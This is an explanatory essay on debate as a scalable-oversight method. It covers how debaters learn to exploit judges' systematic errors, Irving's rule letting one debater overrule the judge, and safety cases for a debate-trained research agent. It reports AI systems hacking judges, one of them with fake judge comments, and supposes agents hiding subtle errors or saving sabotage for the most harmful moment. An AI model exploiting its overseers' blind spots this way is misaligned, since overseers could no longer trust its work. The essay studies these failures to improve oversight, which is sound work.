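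When the judge's errors cluster in certain debates, an honest debater with one sound line does better and one with many does worse. In the extreme case, the judge is wrong about every ending in 10% of debates and about none in the rest. The dishonest debater then wins 10% of debates, whether the honest one has one sound line or many. Ten arguments that all depend on the variable's limit therefore help little more than one. The crash is more useful to Bob because the judge can see it without knowing about the limit.

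The calculations also assume that both debaters know where the errors are. If neither knows, the dishonest side wins 10% of debates. If only the dishonest debater knows, and can also predict the honest debater's moves, extra sound lines don't help, and the dishonest side again wins 97% of debates with five turns each.

Debaters will probably find at least some of the errors, because each verdict in training gives them information about the judge. Carro and colleagues call exploiting judges' weaknesses "judge hacking". They cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice discovered the systematic error that she exploited with fake comments from the judge without being told about it.

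### Arguments with a margin

A protocol can require that an argument still hold if some of its support turns out to be wrong, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does with its rule against overly sensitive claims. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. If she counts 50 such papers, one mistake is enough to overturn her majority, whereas if she counts 66, it takes 17 mistakes.

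A margin can also help an honest Alice avoid the judge's blind spots. Suppose 66 papers support her, but the judge would wrongly reject 10 of them. A dishonest Bob will pick one of those 10. If Alice knows which they are, she can leave them out and claim only 56. She still has a majority, although 7 mistakes are now enough to overturn it. Each systematic error reduces her margin, and if the judge would wrongly reject 17 of the papers, she can no longer claim a majority.

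*How to Avoid Debate* makes a similar assumption about its single AI. The paper calls a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the human answers can't change the result. It suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing may avoid an error caused by the wording, but asking more people doesn't help if they share a false belief.

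Some important claims have hardly any margin. The paper's own example of an expensive task is checking every passage of a long legal contract, and one bad passage can spoil a contract. Likewise, a program is correct only if every line is. Suppose that for each line of a sound program, there is an independent 10% chance that the judge would believe a false objection to it. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge can then find a winning objection to a 17-line program with a probability of

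1 − 0.9¹⁷ = 0.83.

Alice's best protection is to have more than one way to defend each line, such as a proof and a test.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In a May 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, suggested a way to build this kind of robustness into debate. The idea is roughly as follows.

1. Imagine expanding the whole tree of arguments and counterarguments, and having a person answer the question at the end of each branch. Debate is meant to reach the same result more cheaply.
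2. Treat the person as a "human oracle", which gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. This allows for both random and systematic errors.
3. Assume that the person is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions in some stated distribution. Nobody has to know which questions these are.
4. Let Bob mark up to a share ε of the questions in that distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

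If Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can use this power to mark the questions on which the judge would wrongly side with her and correct the answers. But a dishonest Bob can also use it to replace right answers with wrong ones when her claim is true, so she needs an argument that survives those changes. Irving concludes that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The rule therefore prevents misses but causes more false alarms, because some true claims have no such argument.

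Bob can't write out his marks, since he would need one for every possible question. Irving instead proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. The organisers ask Cliff whether a question is marked, and reset him after each answer so that he can't adapt his marks to the course of the debate. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff will do and can plan accordingly.

The organisers also have to check that Cliff doesn't mark too much, by asking him about questions sampled from the distribution. This takes no human judgement, so they could easily sample 10,000 questions, enough to measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

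A weakness of the method is that Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter. Irving would prefer to build up the marks as the debate goes on, but doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same questions. The method would also be hard to test on people. AISI points out that experimenters can't fully reproduce such snapshots with human debaters, so they might have to ask the person playing Bob to write down general rules for his marks beforehand.

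### Chosen errors do more damage than scattered ones

Irving's rule is much more demanding than the 38% limit suggests, because Bob chooses where the errors go. A debate with five turns each and two options per turn has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible endings. Suppose all of Alice's options are sound. Bob must prepare for both of her options on each turn, but he needs only one good reply to each. He can therefore guarantee a win by making the judge wrong about 2⁵ = 32 endings, about 3% of the total. If the errors were scattered at random, he would probably lose even if the judge were wrong about 30% of the endings.

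Each extra turn halves the share he needs. After ten turns each, he needs only about 0.1% of the endings.

An argument that pools evidence can withstand far more chosen errors than this. If 66 of 99 papers support Alice and the majority decides the verdict, Bob has to overwrite 17 answers (17%) to change it. This is a reason for debate designers to prefer arguments that combine many pieces of evidence over long chains of choices. But then someone has to judge more than one piece, or a protocol has to sample them, which takes many debates.

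### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted an assumption about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions people would want to settle by debate have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, and use these answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. This requires knowing the distribution of questions, which he admitted is hard. Alternatively, developers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want done, then reduce it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

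Asking experts seems the better way to set ε, although it can't reveal mistakes that the experts share. The other method, raising ε until the system stops being useful, bases the value on what developers can tolerate rather than on the judge's error rate. If the system stops being useful at ε = 2% and the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, the developers will choose a value below 2% and have no guarantee of safety.

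Wei Dai also worried that all the answers relevant to a debate might fit inside the fraction that Bob can overwrite. His example replaces the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will stop. The debate is about whether one program stops, and the distribution covers all programs equally. Bob can overwrite every answer that bears on this program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the whole. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

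The same thing could easily happen with a human judge. Suppose the distribution covers a million everyday questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then overwrite 10,000 answers, which is more than enough to cover all 1,024 endings of the debate described above, so Alice loses however good her argument is.

Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε. One remedy is to measure the fraction of questions the judge gets wrong over only those that could come up in the debate. If that fraction were at most 1%, Bob could overwrite only 10 of the 1,024 endings, fewer than the 32 he needs. But the organisers would have to know that the judge is that accurate on those questions, which is a much stronger assumption than being right about 99% of everyday ones.

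Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and these are mostly random, but manipulation can produce mistakes that all go in the direction the manipulator wants. Two judges with the same error rate ε could therefore pose very different risks.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, which people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which judges face at the end of debates once the debaters have learned to play well.

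Suppose a judge is always wrong about 1% of ordinary questions and always right about the rest. The judge's error rate, ε, is then 1% on the natural distribution. If trained debaters end 40% of debates on one of the questions the judge gets wrong, ε is 40% on the induced distribution. The judge would still score 99% on a test of ordinary questions.

Studies of code review provide evidence only about errors from something like the natural distribution. Industrial inspections count bugs that programmers made by accident. In experiments with planted bugs, the bugs a researcher chooses may be harder or easier to catch than usual, but nobody has trained an AI to find the ones that these reviewers miss. The same is true of studies that planted errors in research papers and spreadsheets. The error rates estimated earlier are therefore more reliable for a debater who makes honest mistakes than for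 one who has learned the judge's weaknesses.

Debate experiments don't fill this gap either. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results show how judges do on average, not how they would do on the worst claims a debater could steer towards. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* comes slightly closer to testing the worst case, since the researchers kept only the rhetorical devices that worked on AI judges.

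But developers can always observe the induced distribution, as Irving notes, by running the trained debaters and recording the questions, whereas they may not know the natural one. A company could take 300 questions that judges had recently answered and give them to experts with plenty of time. If the experts agreed with all 300 answers, the judges' error rate, by the experts' standard, would very likely be below 1%. The company would have to repeat this as training went on, since the debaters will look for new weaknesses when the old ones stop working.

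### What training leaves behind

An AI that doesn't intend to deceive anyone can still learn to make mistakes that people don't notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute with Irving as a co-author, considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers decide whether the next is safe. The paper argues that even without deliberate sabotage, the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

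One of its main reasons, mentioned earlier, is that training on people's approval leaves behind the mistakes they don't notice. Suppose an AI makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one, and each round of training removes the errors they catch.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers catch |
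|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The AI's work gets much better in this example, and the number of errors that reviewers miss falls from 18 to about 7. But the original detection rate of 82% becomes very misleading. After two rounds, reviewers find 1.6 errors on average. If the company still relies on the original rate, it will conclude that there were about 2 errors in total, when there were 9. Testing reviewers by planting the original mix of errors would give the same false reassurance.

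The example is also optimistic, because training might teach the AI to replace obvious errors with new, subtle ones, such as leaving out a test that would expose a bug.

Reviewers may also overlook some kinds of AI mistakes because people rarely make them. The paper imagines an AI agent that designs a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model under test might see the name and behave well. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer who has only checked human work might not think to look for it.

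Debate should help with both problems, since Bob's job is to look for errors that the judge would miss. The paper argues that this is probably not enough, because breaking a question into smaller ones doesn't always remove the need for difficult judgement. For example, a debate about whether a new AI is safe might depend on how relevant an experiment on a different model is. That is a small question, but experts could still reasonably disagree about it. According to the paper, breaking up the question should still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true is an open question.

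Experts can also all be wrong about the same thing. The paper gives the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. A jury of leading physicists would have been wrong about this in every debate. Later experiments corrected the mistake, but if a company wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe and releases it, the AI may cause harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

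Combining small judgements creates a further problem. Suppose ten papers all conclude that an AI is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is about 0.0006%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how the AI works, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is false and makes every conclusion wrong, the probability is at least 10%. A judge could assess each paper's uncertainty correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. According to the paper, existing oversight protocols have no good way of handling this.

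### How much error a safety case can allow

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent trained by debate to do research inside an AI company. The agent would work in a sealed datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and then send out something like a research paper. The company would reset the datacentre after each period and keep training the agent on debates about its actions.

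The sketch requires a limit on the judge's systematic errors but not on random ones, which should average out over training. Systematic errors can arise because people are wrong about the world, or because the AI model that stands in for them during training incorrectly predicts what they would say. If each of these problems affects up to 5% of questions, together they could affect up to 10%.

The sketch then assumes that a well-trained agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, and that continued training keeps this share below a limit, ε. (This is the agent's error rate, not the judge's, but the agent may well learn to be wrong wherever the judge reliably rewards it for being wrong.) Buhl and colleagues don't know where the remaining mistakes will be, so they assume that the agent uses every one to do as much harm as it can.

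Safety then depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a period and would need 20 bad ones to sabotage the research. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. At 2%, it is about 53%. A fairly small mistake in estimating ε could therefore invalidate a safety case that looked convincing. The chances may also not be independent, since an agent could save its bad actions for the period when they would do the most harm.

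As an extra precaution, the company would hold several debates about the final paper and use the paper only if it won every one. This works well against random misses. If each debate has a 20% chance of passing a false paper, five debates would all pass it only about 0.03% of the time. But if the judge consistently misses the kind of flaw the paper has, all five debates may well pass it, and a debater trained to win would have good reason to look for that kind of flaw.

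Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring people's systematic errors with trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. They warn that the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, and that nobody knows what level of systematic error is "low enough". They also consider their argument weak with current techniques. The argument covers only settings where serious harm takes many bad actions. If one bad action is enough to cause serious harm, an agent with a 1% error rate would almost certainly cause it within 1,000 attempts.
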